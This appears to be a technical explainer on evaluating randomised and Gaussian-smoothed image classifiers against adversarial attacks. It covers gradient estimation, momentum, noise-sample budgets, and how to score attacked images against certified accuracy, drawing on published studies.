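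If the lengths of the gradient estimates vary a lot, the attack can divide by a typical length from earlier steps instead of the current batch's length. The divisor then doesn't depend on the current noise, so the average step points in the direction of the average gradient. For this direction to be unbiased, the attack must use −∇Ĝ, because dividing by an earlier length doesn't remove the bias that the logarithm introduces. The drawback is that individual steps vary in size again.

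Raw steps shrink as the gradient does, but normalised steps keep their length, so near the end of an attack, an image close to the best point in the ball keeps jumping past it. Salman and colleagues also adapted DDN (decoupled direction and norm) to smoothed classifiers. DDN looks for the closest adversarial image instead of the worst one in a ball, and it handles the overshooting with a step size that they reduced gradually from 1 to 0.01.

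### Signs follow the majority of draws

The sign of an estimate can be more misleading than its direction. Suppose one pixel's gradient is +10 on a tenth of the noise draws and −1 on the rest. Its mean is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = +0.1, so the attack should increase the pixel. With one sample per step, the sign is positive 10% of the time and negative 90% of the time, so the average sign is −0.8. The attack therefore moves the pixel the wrong way on average, and taking more steps moves it further.

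Averaging over a batch before taking the sign helps, but accuracy does not rise steadily with batch size. With 10 samples, a single +10 outweighs nine draws of −1, and the sign is right 65% of the time. With 12 samples, the average is positive only if at least two draws are +10, which lowers the figure to 34%. Reliable signs need far more samples because the mean is small compared with the standard deviation of 3.3. Even with 1,100 samples, the sign is right only about five times in six.

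The example uses a skewed distribution on purpose. The sign of a single draw tends to match the sign of the gradient's median rather than its mean, and the two signs agree when the distribution is symmetric. The pixels most likely to get the wrong sign have a small mean gradient and a few large values on one side. If the loss is roughly linear in the pixels, an error in any one of them has little effect, though errors in many could add up.

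Signs suit the ℓ∞ ball, where the best change for a linear loss moves every pixel to its limit in the direction of its gradient. In an ℓ2 ball, taking signs loses useful information even when the gradient is exact. If the gradient's entries are distributed like normal draws, the angle between the gradient and its sign vector is about 37° (a cosine of 0.80). There is therefore little reason to use signs when testing Gaussian smoothing.

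### Momentum and the order of operations

Momentum is a running sum of gradients from successive steps:

v_t = μ v_{t−1} + ĝ_t

The attack moves along v_t instead of the latest estimate ĝ_t. The constant μ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old gradients lose weight. If the true gradient hardly changes from step to step and each step draws fresh noise, the ratio of signal power to noise power in v_t is (1 + μ)/(1 − μ) times that of one estimate. For μ = 0.9 the factor is 19, so with batches of 10 samples, v_t is as precise as a single estimate from 190 samples, without drawing more samples per step.

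The weighted average age of the gradients in the momentum sum is μ/(1 − μ), or 9 steps when μ = 0.9 and 99 when μ = 0.99. On a curved loss surface, the gradient changes as the image moves, so these old gradients become out of date. Momentum also does not average out any noise if the attack reuses the same random draws at every step.

Attacks that take raw gradient steps benefit less from momentum than one might expect from the factor of 19. Each gradient eventually moves the image by 1/(1 − μ) times its own length, spread over later steps, so on a nearly linear loss momentum amounts to a larger step size with a delay. An attack without momentum also averages the noise, by adding up its steps. Momentum has a clearer advantage when the attack averages the gradients first and then normalises the result or takes its sign.

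For the lopsided pixel, with one sample per step and μ = 0.99, an attack that adds up raw gradients and then takes the sign of the sum moves the pixel in the right direction about 65% of the time. If the attack instead takes the sign of each gradient before adding, 90% of those signs are wrong, and the running sum settles around a value with the wrong sign.

The same holds for normalising, and here the logarithm matters. In the two-draw example with one sample per step and μ = 0.9, an attack that accumulates −∇p and normalises the sum has an average step less than 2° from the true direction. If it accumulates −∇p/p, the average step is about 52° off. The logarithm did no harm without momentum, but a tester who adds momentum to SmoothAdv in this way should drop it. The logarithm would also give later gradients more weight as the attack lowers G. That effect is separate from the bias and could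 be useful, because later gradients are more relevant.

The advantage of taking signs first is that no single step can dominate the sum. In a raw sum, one very large gradient can distort the result for many steps. Normalising each batch's gradient before adding it is a compromise that limits any one batch's influence but keeps the relative sizes of the gradient values across pixels.

Momentum attacks came from work on transfer, where an attacker builds an adversarial image on one network and uses it against another. *Immune Defense* (2023) describes MI-FGSM, an iterative sign attack with momentum, as a way to stabilise the updates and escape poor local maxima. VMI-FGSM also corrects each gradient using how gradients varied around the previous image, which Torchattacks measures with five nearby images by default. A smoothed classifier's gradient is already an average over a neighbourhood,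 so this correction probably adds little. The library's default momentum constant is 1.0 for both attacks, so old gradients keep their full weight. That may be harmless over the default ten steps but is a doubtful choice over hundreds.

### A stronger attack on random image transformations

The fullest study of these choices is *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, by Chawin Sitawarin, Zachary Golan-Strieb and David Wagner. It responds to Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a 2019 defence that applies many image transformations in random order. BaRT's designers had reported a 24-fold increase in robust accuracy over earlier defences.

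Some of BaRT's transformations have no useful derivative, so its designers estimated gradients by training a small network to imitate each one and backpropagating through the imitations. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and 40 steps. On a version with only differentiable transformations, the attack reduced accuracy to 65.3% with the imitation gradients and to 26.1% with the exact gradients. Ignoring the transformations in the backward pass reduced it to 41.3%, so the trained imitations worked less well than leaving the transformations out. The bias from the imitations weakened the attack by 39 points, and a bias of this kind has no reason to shrink with more noise samples.

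They then built the strongest defence of this type that they could, so that a successful attack would be informative. The final Imagenette version uses 18 types of transformation, including blurs, flips, compression and noise, and applies up to 14 of them to each copy of the image. An automated search tuned the strengths of the transformations. The defence averages the network's probabilities over 20 transformed copies, and each accuracy is a mean over ten evaluations of 1,000 test images.

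Their attack changed the loss, the backward pass and the optimiser. For the loss, they compared the four options described earlier, with mean loss (the usual EOT) as the baseline. All the attacks used signed gradients.

For the backward pass, they tried four techniques from the literature on transfer attacks. Only the skip gradient method (SGM), which applies to residual networks, helped consistently. Each block in such a network adds a correction to its input, and the gradient flows back both through the correction and through the direct connection that skips it. SGM multiplies the part that comes through the correction by 0.5, so the result deliberately differs from the gradient of the loss.

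The table shows accuracy on Imagenette after attacks with 10 samples per step.

| Attack | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss (baseline EOT) | 82.3% | 73.4% | 71.7% |
| Cross-entropy of mean probability | 82.4% | 71.1% | 65.1% |
| Mean-logit margin | 80.7% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| Margin with momentum from transfer attacks | 78.5% | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| Margin with SGM | 80.1% | 63.8% | 51.7% |

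The signed gradients may explain why cross-entropy of the mean logits roughly matched the margin, since their gradients have nearly the same signs when one wrong class leads. Momentum helped at 50 steps and hurt at 200 and 800.

Sitawarin and colleagues found that aggregated momentum (AggMo) made the largest difference. It keeps several running sums with different momentum constants and moves the image along their average. They used it because ordinary momentum helped but was very sensitive to its constant μ, and the best value changed with the dataset and the transformations. AggMo gave much the same result with any number of sums from four upwards, and they used six. The attack takes the sign of each batch's gradient before adding it to the sums.

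The full attack combines the margin, SGM and AggMo.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Baseline EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Full attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

On Imagenette, the baseline had made a defence with almost no robustness look fairly strong. Without the new loss and SGM, AggMo brought accuracy down to 23%, though much more slowly. The new loss and SGM without momentum brought it down to 51%. On CIFAR-10, where the budget was 8/255, all the changes together improved the attack by only four points. That defence may be more robust, or the attack may suit it less well, and these experiments do not show which.

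AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks designed for deterministic classifiers, did much worse than the plain baseline on both datasets. It usually stops attacking an image as soon as the classifier misclassifies it. Against a random defence, that error may come from an unlucky draw, and the classifier may label the image correctly the next time. Even when Sitawarin and colleagues counted every image that was misclassified at least once during the attack, accuracy on Imagenette fell only to 77.3%. AutoAttack's mode for random defences, which averages 20 gradients per step, left accuracy at 88.6% when they evaluated the finished images once.

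The full attack was also slow. It took more than 1,000 steps for accuracy to level off, which limited its use in training, so Sitawarin and colleagues trained the defence against a 50-step version. This raised accuracy under the full attack from 6.3% to 8.7% on Imagenette and from 29.9% to 41.3% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary adversarial training, with no random transformations, reached 37.1% and 45.3% respectively.

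### Why the attack improved

Sitawarin and colleagues support their explanation based on gradient variance by citing a result for gradient methods on smooth convex problems. The error after T steps is of order 1/T + s/√T, where s is the standard deviation of the gradient estimates. When T is large, the second term dominates, so halving s cuts the number of steps needed to reach a given error by three quarters. An attack's loss surface is not convex, so the result is only a guide, but in their measurements the stronger attacks did have lower variance.

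They also list unbiased gradients as an advantage of the margin over cross-entropy, but this cannot explain why the margin beat cross-entropy of the mean probability by seven points at 800 steps. With signed gradients, the cross-entropy attack takes the same steps as an attack on the mean probability, whose gradient estimate is unbiased. The gap must come from averaging logits instead of probabilities, which changes both the objective and how much each copy contributes to the gradient.

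The baseline's last place does not show that mean loss is a weaker objective than the alternatives, because the baseline was also the only attack that drew a new random order of transformations for every copy. The others drew one order at each step and shared it among all the copies in the batch. When Sitawarin and colleagues gave the baseline a shared order too, it reduced accuracy to 51.4% instead of 70.8%. This 19-point gain is larger than the 13-point gap between the baseline and the margin at 800 steps.

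They present the shared order as a worthwhile trade of some bias for lower variance. The gradient in any one step is biased because it reflects a single order, but the measured variance fell from 0.97 to 0.94. They measured variance on signed gradients from single samples, whose entries are all +1 or −1, so the variance is one minus the squared average sign. The drop therefore means that the squared average sign doubled, from 0.03 to 0.06, which helps about as much as doubling the number of samples.

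However, more samples did not strengthen the baseline attack. At 200 steps, the classifier's accuracy under that attack was 74.8% with 5 samples, 74.5% with 10 and 76.1% with 20. Under the margin attack, it fell from 70.7% to 62.5%. If variance had been limiting the baseline, four times as many samples should have strengthened it. Sharing the order must have helped in some other way as well, but the experiments do not show how.

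The large gain from AggMo also has more than one possible cause. Accumulating signed gradients raises the effective step size, which may explain some of the improvement. Momentum also helps keep pixels at the ℓ∞ limit. Once a pixel reaches its upper limit, a positive running sum holds it there through several negative signs, whereas without momentum each wrong sign moves it off the limit. The limit therefore has the effect of taking the sign again after the signed gradients have been averaged.

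SGM provides the cleanest evidence that a biased gradient can make a better attack. With the same loss, samples and number of steps, halving the contribution of the residual branches lowered accuracy from 58.3% to 51.7%. Together with the 39 points lost to the imitation networks, this suggests that we can't predict a bias's effect well from its size unless we also know its direction.

### What carries over to Gaussian smoothing

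The cancellation of 1/Ĝ and the biases from normalising and taking signs follow from algebra, so they apply equally to a Gaussian-smoothed classifier. The measured gains carry over less well, because random orders and discrete choices of transformation create a kind of scatter that Gaussian noise lacks, and because the attack budgets differ greatly. An ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 on a 224 × 224 colour photograph permits a change of ℓ2 length 24, whereas tests of Gaussian smoothing on ImageNet commonly use an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

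In the study, the version of the defence closest to Gaussian smoothing only adds noise, of seven types including Gaussian. It kept 8.4% accuracy after a 200-step attack with 20 samples, the most of any single group of transformations. Four of the seven groups fell to zero, and Sitawarin and colleagues expected the rest to do so with more steps. At that budget, we can infer very little from the result about a smoothed classifier near its certified radius.

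Whether AggMo or SGM would strengthen SmoothAdv is an open question. Testing this would take little compute, since neither needs extra passes through the network, but the certificate would limit any gain.

No direct replication of the study appears to exist, but later tests of other random defences bear on parts of it. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examines a defence that scored 61.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Direct attacks converged poorly because the rule that combined the defence's outputs hid the gradient. Attacks worked better when they replaced that rule with a plain average and then transferred the resulting images to the real defence. As with SGM, the gradient of a slightly different model was more useful than the exact gradient.

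Sampling noise limits attacks on some randomised defences but not others. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) found that EOT was no stronger against its defence than ordinary PGD with a single draw per step. *DRIFT* (2025) found that raising the number of samples per step from 5 to 20 lowered another defence's accuracy by about 19 points at the larger budgets.

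## Spending the sampling budget: how many noise samples, and fresh or reused

An attack with m noise samples per step and T steps needs m × T forward and backward passes through the network for each image. More samples make the gradient estimate more accurate at each step, and more steps help the attack follow a curved loss surface. A tester with limited computing time has to divide it between samples and steps, and must also decide whether to draw new noise at every step or reuse the same samples throughout.

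### What published attacks spend

Published budgets differ by a factor of 100. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) used one of the larger ones in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, where they adapted SmoothAdv to test classifiers that label each image from a single noisy copy.

| Attack | m × T | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, ImageNet | 1,000 × 20 | 20,000 |
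| Salman and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | up to 128 × 20 | up to 2,560 |
| Kumar and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 128 × 20 | 2,560 for each perturbation size |
| *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored*, ImageNet | 16 × 100 | 1,600 |
| *DRIFT*, main tests, ImageNet | 5 × 40 | 200 |

These attacks had different purposes. The poisoned-classifier study allowed ℓ2 perturbations of length 20 and 60 in order to produce pictures that would reveal a hidden trigger, so its setting is weak evidence of how many samples a robustness test needs.

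The attack often takes less computation than checking its result. A backward pass to the pixels takes about as long as a forward pass. Salman and colleagues used 2,560 of each per image, equivalent to roughly 5,000 forward passes, then classified 100,000 noisy copies of each finished image. Using ten times as many attack samples would have increased their total computation by less than half.

A graphics processor can run the m noisy copies in parallel, but the T steps must run one after another. If the copies don't fit in memory, the tester can process them in groups and add up the gradients. When the loss is computed from the mean probability, the code should take the logarithm only after combining all the groups. Averaging the log-loss gradients of eight groups of 16 copies gives the same bias as using 16 samples, even though the attack processes 128.

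### From 1 to 128 samples on CIFAR-10

Salman and colleagues measured the effect of m by attacking Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers with 20-step PGD, using 1 to 128 noise samples per step. At each radius, they plotted the highest accuracy among classifiers with σ between 0.12 and 1.0.

With one noise sample, SmoothAdv was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base network, which ignores the noise. The distance between the noisy copies and the original image may explain this. At σ = 0.5, a noisy CIFAR-10 copy typically lies about 28 units from the original, while a typical attack budget is 0.5. A gradient from one copy is taken at a distant point in a random direction. Ordinary PGD takes its gradient at the point around which the copies are sampled, and although this differs from the smoothed gradient, it has no sampling noise.

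The attack became stronger as m grew, and the measured accuracy moved closer to the certified accuracy. Salman and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement beyond 128 samples. This suggests sampling noise had stopped limiting the attack at 20 steps, but the attack could still have used too few steps or the wrong objective. An improvement against one classifier also might not show in the plots if another classifier remained the most robust at that radius.

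Images that the network classifies with great confidence may need more noise samples. Suppose only 2% of an image's noisy copies lie close enough to a decision boundary to have a useful gradient. A batch of 16 then has a 72% chance of containing none of them, in which case rescaling its tiny gradient to unit length gives a nearly arbitrary step. The chance of drawing no useful copies falls to 8% with a batch of 128 and 0.6% with 256.

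Salman and colleagues also varied the number of noise samples, m, in adversarial training, where the network learns from attacked images. Networks trained with more samples, up to eight, tended to have higher certified accuracy. Because a certificate does not depend on any attack, this is evidence that the better gradients were useful. However, the same m samples were also used to make the noisy copies on which the network was trained, so the comparison does not separate the effect of better gradients from that of more training examples per update.

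### The angle between the attack and the tested classifier

Däubener and Fischer explain geometrically why more samples help. They study stochastic neural networks, which average their outputs over random draws of noise, weights or active neurons. The attacker computes a perturbation from one set of draws, but the defender classifies the result with another, so the attack direction is at some angle α to the steepest direction of the classifier used at test time.

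For a linear classifier, this angle determines exactly how long the perturbation must be. Let M be the right class's lead over a wrong class c under the test-time draws, and let α be the angle between the perturbation r and −∇M. The perturbation fails to make c overtake the right class if and only if

‖r‖ < M / ( ‖∇M‖ cos α )

or α is at least 90°, in which case no length is enough. The attack as a whole fails when this holds for every wrong class. With a lead of 1 and a gradient of length 2, a perfectly aligned attack needs a perturbation of length 0.5, and one that is 60° off needs 1.0.

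Däubener and Fischer extend the condition to curved classifiers whose gradient changes at a limited rate L, by adding L‖r‖/2 to ‖∇M‖ cos α. The extended condition guarantees that some attacks fail but misses others that also fail. It was very loose on 100 clothing images from FashionMNIST, where the share of images it covered fell towards zero as perturbations grew. The linear condition is only an approximation for a neural network, but it predicted the measured accuracy well for small perturbations.

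They conjecture that the expected angle grows with the variance of the gradient and shrinks as the average gradient gets longer, and simulations with 1,000-dimensional normal vectors agree. A simple formula makes this concrete. Let k be the number of samples at which the noise power in the gradient estimate equals its signal power, and let n be the number of test-time samples. If the noise is spread over many pixels,

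cos α ≈ √( m/(m + k) ) · √( n/(n + k) )

An attacker can raise the first factor towards 1 by increasing m but cannot control the second. Däubener and Fischer conclude that extra attack samples can never completely remove the protection from randomness. But they also show that the test-time gradient is longer when n is small, which on average cancels the effect of the larger angle in the condition above. The angle that remains after a very large number of attack samples therefore gives the defender no protection on average.

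The experiments used single-step attacks with 1 to 1,000 samples. Accuracy under attack fell as the number of samples rose, but the point at which more samples stopped helping much differed widely between networks. For a network with Gaussian input noise of variance 0.05, using five or more samples instead of one made very little difference. For a Bayesian network, which draws its weights at random, increasing the number from 100 to 1,000 strengthened the attack very little.

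The published averages for gradient length and spread give a rough estimate of k for the FashionMNIST networks. It is about 1 for the two networks with input noise, 3 for the Bayesian network and 28 for an "infinite mixture", another network with random weights. The networks with input noise are the closest to randomised smoothing, but they were small and their noise was mild. Results in Salman and colleagues' test kept improving up to 128 samples, which suggests that k can be much larger for deep networks.

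More samples per step also strengthened 100-step PGD attacks that drew new noise at each step. Däubener and Fischer note that such attacks already use many draws over their run, so a few per step may be enough. In a further test on the 100-class CIFAR-100 benchmark, accuracy fell from 48.0% with one sample to 45.0% with five and 43.9% with ten. The average cosine rose from 0.20 to 0.26 and then only to 0.27, so most of the remaining angle probably had causes other than attack sampling. Some of that angle would come from taking signs, because the attack used an ℓ∞ limit.

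The number of test-time samples hardly affected accuracy. The table compares 1 and 100 test-time samples, before and after an attack that used 100 samples.

| Network | Clean, n = 1 | Clean, n = 100 | Attacked, n = 1 | Attacked, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 83.0% | 85.2% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| Infinite mixture | 79.2% | 85.7% | 44.7% | 48.0% |
| Input noise, variance 0.05 | 87.0% | 88.6% | 36.2% | 35.9% |
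| Input noise, variance 0.1 | 85.8% | 88.3% | 40.6% | 39.7% |
| Dropout 0.3 (CIFAR-10) | 92.1% | 92.7% | 42.6% | 42.8% |
| Dropout 0.6 (CIFAR-10) | 92.7% | 93.7% | 47.2% | 47.0% |

The infinite mixture is the exception, and its clean accuracy also rose the most.

All these networks average their outputs. Däubener and Fischer say their results do not apply directly to Cohen and colleagues' classifier, which counts votes, though they expect the results would probably transfer. At least the finding about test-time samples should be applied to voting classifiers with caution, because Salman and colleagues' voting procedure can abstain, and they found that accuracy under attack rose with n as abstentions became rarer.

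### Fresh noise or fixed noise

With fresh noise, the attack draws m new samples at every step, and the errors in successive gradients partly cancel. With fixed noise, it reuses the same m samples at every step, so the errors push the image in much the same direction throughout.

The table uses a linear loss to show how large the difference can be. The attack takes 20 unit-direction steps of length ε/10, the step size given by Salman and colleagues' rule, with k = 30. The values show how far the image ends up along the true gradient, as a fraction of the budget ε.

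| Samples per step | Fresh noise | Fixed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 128 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

An attack that draws 8 fresh noise samples per step uses 160 different samples over 20 steps. An attack that reuses the same samples at every step would need 160 of them to do as well, and twenty times the computation. Fresh sampling has a smaller advantage on a curved loss surface, where gradients from early steps become out of date, but the errors from a fixed sample still don't cancel across steps.

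Reusing the same noise samples at every step makes the attack a deterministic optimisation problem. The loss on those samples has an exact gradient, so the attack can shorten its step whenever the loss fails to rise, and a rerun gives the same image. Salman and colleagues said they reused samples during training for stability.

With fixed noise, the attack may overfit, finding a perturbation that fools the network on the few draws it used but on hardly any others. In the linear example, the loss rises 1 + k/m times as fast on the attack's own draws as on new ones. This factor is 4.75 with m = 8 samples and 1.23 with m = 128. A large gap between the two losses means that m is too small for fixed noise.

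There is little direct evidence on smoothed classifiers. Kumar and colleagues ran a data-poisoning experiment, which altered training images so that networks trained on them would do badly on ordinary images. To adapt the method to smoothing, they averaged the loss over 8 noise draws and reused the same draws for 20 steps. They reported that the attack became "much less effective" at large noise levels. Overfitting to those draws would explain this, because gradients usually vary more between noisy copies of an image when the noise is stronger. But they did not try fresh noise, so the small number of samples or the smoothing itself could equally be responsible.

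*Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tests a defence that splits a network into blocks and trains several versions of each block with different weights. Each query takes a random path through the blocks, with up to 900 possible paths in the tests. An attack that held the randomness fixed did worse against this defence than the standard attack. For a defence that adds Gaussian noise, they describe the version with fixed randomness as the base network. The ordinary PGD attack that beat SmoothAdv at m = 1 also targets the base network, so fixing the randomness is not always weaker than drawing one noise sample per step.

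Shared draws are more clearly useful for comparing two images. Suppose the images' vote shares for the right class are 0.80 and 0.79, and the base classifier has a flat boundary. With the same noise for both, their votes differ on only 1% of draws. With independent noise, the variance of the difference in vote shares is about 33 times as large, so an equally precise comparison takes about 33 times as many samples. An attack can therefore use fresh noise for its gradients and a shared set of draws to choose among candidate images.

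The final score needs separate noise draws from those used to choose the perturbation. Kumar and colleagues tried 16 perturbation sizes per image in their test-time attack, used 100 noise draws to choose among them, and reported accuracy on another 100.

### A defence that makes gradients disagree

A defence can deliberately raise k, the number of draws an attacker must average to get a usable gradient. *DRIFT* does this by training four small image filters so that the gradients through them point in different directions, then placing one at random in front of an ordinary network.

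The paper measured this on ImageNet with a vision transformer, an attack with an ℓ∞ limit and 5, 10 or 20 samples per step.

| Budget | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 2/255 | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

At the smallest perturbation budget, accuracy almost levelled off by 20 samples. At the two largest, the last doubling of the sample count still lowered it by about 6 points, so even the 20-sample figures are probably too high. The paper's main results give 56.7% for this network at a perturbation budget of 4/255, which is close to the five-sample figure here and 18 points above the 20-sample one. The measurements also contain some error, since 82.0% is slightly higher than the 80.5% the paper reports without any attack.

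Random sampling is unnecessary for this defence because it has only four filters. A tester can compute the exact average by running each filter once per step, which isn't possible with Gaussian noise. This takes four passes, one fewer than in the main tests. If the filters are equally likely, five random draws miss at least one of them 77% of the time.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern across several randomised networks. Under ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, 29% of attacks failed against the undefended network, 40% against a network with Gaussian noise in its layers, and 70% against their defence with 900 paths. The spread of the input gradient rose in the same order, and they call the correlation strong. Greater spread may reflect real robustness, because a perturbation must work on many networks at once. But it also weakens any attack that averages too few draws, and the two effects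 can't be separated using a correlation measured with PGD alone.

### Choosing m and T

A tester can estimate k before running a full attack. For each of a few dozen images, the tester draws two independent batches of m noisy copies and computes the cosine similarity between their gradient estimates, which should be about m/(m + k). If batches of 32 give a cosine of 0.4, then k is about 48. Because k changes as the image approaches the decision boundary, the measurement is worth repeating on partly attacked images.

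To choose m, one can start near k, run the attack with fresh noise on a few hundred images, and score the results on separate draws. One can then double m, keeping T and everything else the same, until accuracy stops falling. Using the same images in each run makes small changes easier to see. With 500 images and accuracy near 50%, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points, but if only 3% of the images change outcome between two runs, the difference has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Two doublings in a row without a clear fall are safer evidence than one, because this error can mask a small improvement.

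Once accuracy has levelled off, the tester can vary the balance between m and T while keeping m × T fixed. From 128 × 20, for example, they could try 64 × 40, 32 × 80 and 256 × 10, adjusting the step size to keep the total path length the same. On a linear loss with fresh noise, the accuracy of the attack's overall direction depends only on m × T. Any difference between the runs therefore comes from curvature, which favours more steps, or from problems caused by small batches.

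Sitawarin and colleagues' attacks on random image transformations fit this rule fairly well. When their margin attack used 10 samples and 200 steps, doubling the samples lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, and quadrupling the steps instead lowered it by 7.8, or 3.9 per doubling. Between 50 and 200 steps, each doubling lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, so for short attacks, adding steps was a better use of compute than adding samples.

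The number of samples m cannot be too small. If the total path length is 2ε, the image can move the full distance ε along the true gradient only if the cosine at each step is at least one half, which requires m to be at least k/3. Below k/3, the attack needs longer steps as well as more of them. Smaller batches also increase the biases from the logarithm and from normalising, though momentum can partly offset the extra sampling noise.

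For the full test set, the tester can run a small attack on every image first, then a larger one only on the images where the first failed. A 16 × 20 run takes 320 passes per image. If it succeeds on 60% of the images and the rest go to a 128 × 20 run, the average is 1,344 passes per image, compared with 2,560 if every image went straight to the larger run. The small attack should count as successful on an image only if the attacked image also fools the classifier on fresh noise.

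## Judging whether the attack was strong enough

After an attack, the tester computes robust accuracy from the altered images. Careless scoring can make this figure too high or too low, but taking enough votes on fresh noise corrects this error. A weak attack also makes the figure too high, which is harder to detect because nobody knows the true robust accuracy.

### Scoring the finished images

Once an attacked image is final, the tester runs the base network on n noisy copies of it, using noise samples that the attack did not use. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues counts the votes and takes the two leading classes. It then applies a two-sided binomial test, which gives the probability that a fair coin would split their votes at least as unevenly. If this probability is α or less, the procedure returns the leading class, and otherwise it abstains. The chance that it returns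 a class other than g's true prediction is at most α. Salman and colleagues used n = 100,000 and α = 0.001.

With these settings, the leading class needs about 50.5% of the votes cast for the top two classes. With n = 100, it needs 67 of the 100 votes. The classifier therefore often abstains when n is small, even without an attack. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.25 abstained 12% of the time at n = 100, 4% at n = 1,000 and 1% at n = 10,000.

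Salman and colleagues count an abstention as an error. This is reasonable, since the user gets no answer, but it means an attack can count as successful even when g is still right. Suppose that, for an attacked image, the right class gets 60% of the votes and one wrong class gets the rest. With n = 100, the procedure abstains about nine times in ten, while with n = 100,000 it almost always returns the right class. It's best to use a large n and report the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

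The tester should also say how the defence combines its outputs on the noisy copies. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) calls the rule for combining several random runs of a defence a "readout", and distinguishes votes, mean scores and mean logits. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) scores a smoothed detector by its average output over 100 noisy copies. The same attacked recordings might succeed more or less often against a detector that used a vote.

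One way to repeat the evaluation with new random seeds is to run a second round of votes on the same images, which checks the scoring. For one purification defence, Du and colleagues needed 27 seconds per image to rescore finished images, compared with 13 minutes for a standard evaluation. When they rescored images made by DiffAttack, accuracy was substantially higher than the figures originally reported from the attack itself.

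A tester can check the attack's strength by rerunning the whole attack several times. If each of five runs leaves accuracy near 50%, but only 35% of the images are still classified correctly after all five, a single run misses many adversarial images. The 35% is then the better estimate of robust accuracy, as long as the tester scores every candidate image on many fresh noise samples.

### Wrong at least once and wrong on average

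Many attack programs check the classifier after every step and stop at the first misclassification. This saves time against a deterministic network, but against a classifier that samples its votes, it counts chance errors as successes. If the classifier returns the majority of 100 votes without a hypothesis test, it errs on about 1.7% of queries for the image with 60% of its votes for the right class. An attack that checks that image 100 times has an 82% chance of seeing at least one error and recording a success. Stopping early can also make an attack look weak when the tester rescores the saved images, as happened to AutoAttack against random image transformations.

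Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, treat repeated queries as a threat in themselves. If a classifier labels an image correctly with probability p on each independent query, it does so N times in a row with probability p^N. They call this advantage to a persistent attacker the "Nag Factor". To measure it, they ran a network on 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and sorted the answers into groups of n votes. They compared this classifier with one that reuses the same noise for every prediction, so that resubmitting an image changes nothing. For every n they tried, including 100, the classifier with fresh noise did worse as the number of attempts grew.

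"Wrong at least once" is the right measure for a spam filter that lets senders try again, but it describes the deployed sampler, not the smoothed classifier g. *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) covers cases in between by defining an adversarial example of level P as an image on which the n-vote classifier differs from g's original answer with probability at least P. With two classes, n = 100 and P = 0.8, each vote must have about a 55% chance of going to the wrong class.

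The choice of measure can greatly change how robust a defence appears. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a small diffusion defence. Because the defence is random, its accuracy fluctuated from step to step. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over steps 50 to 100, and its lowest value was 21.9%. Estimated worst-case robustness was 14.1%.

### The gap between empirical and certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. Apart from sampling error, true robust accuracy lies between this figure and the accuracy that remains after an attack. Salman and colleagues narrowed this gap on Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers by using more noise samples in each step of the attack. The classifiers and their certificates stayed the same, so the higher accuracies measured with fewer samples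 had overstated robustness.

Salman and colleagues don't report the attacked accuracies as numbers, but another of their results limits the size of the remaining gap. They trained new classifiers whose certified accuracy exceeded the accuracy that Cohen and colleagues' classifiers kept under attack. Each row of this table gives the certified accuracy of the best older classifier and the best new one at a given radius, and the older classifiers' attacked accuracy therefore lies between the two.

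| ℓ2 radius | Certified, Cohen and colleagues | Certified, Salman and colleagues | Limit on the older classifiers' gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% | 12 points |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% | 15 points |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% | 16 points |
| 1.5 | 13% | 29% | 16 points |

This comparison also shows that the newer classifiers are more robust than the older ones, because their lower bound is above the older classifiers' upper bound. A stronger attack on the older classifiers could only widen the difference. Comparing the two sets' accuracies under attack would not have been enough to show this, because the same attack may work better against one set than the other.

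A remaining gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy could mean that the attack missed something or that the certificate is too conservative. The certificate assumes a worst-case base classifier, and the certification procedure also counts every vote the leading class did not get as a vote for the runner-up. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 60% and 20%, the exact formula gives a radius of 0.27, but this shortcut gives 0.13. Sampling also caps the radius at about 3.8σ for 100,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, so certified accuracy is zero beyond that radius, however robust the classifier is.

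The vote shares of individual images can sometimes show whether the attack or the certificate is loose. The worst-case argument behind the certificate gives a lower bound on the correct class's share after the attack. For an image that starts at 0.9, with σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of length 0.5, that bound is 0.61. If the attacked image has a share of 0.63, the attack has done almost as well as any attack of that length could. If the share is 0.88, the attack may be weak, or the network may be much more robust than the worst case.

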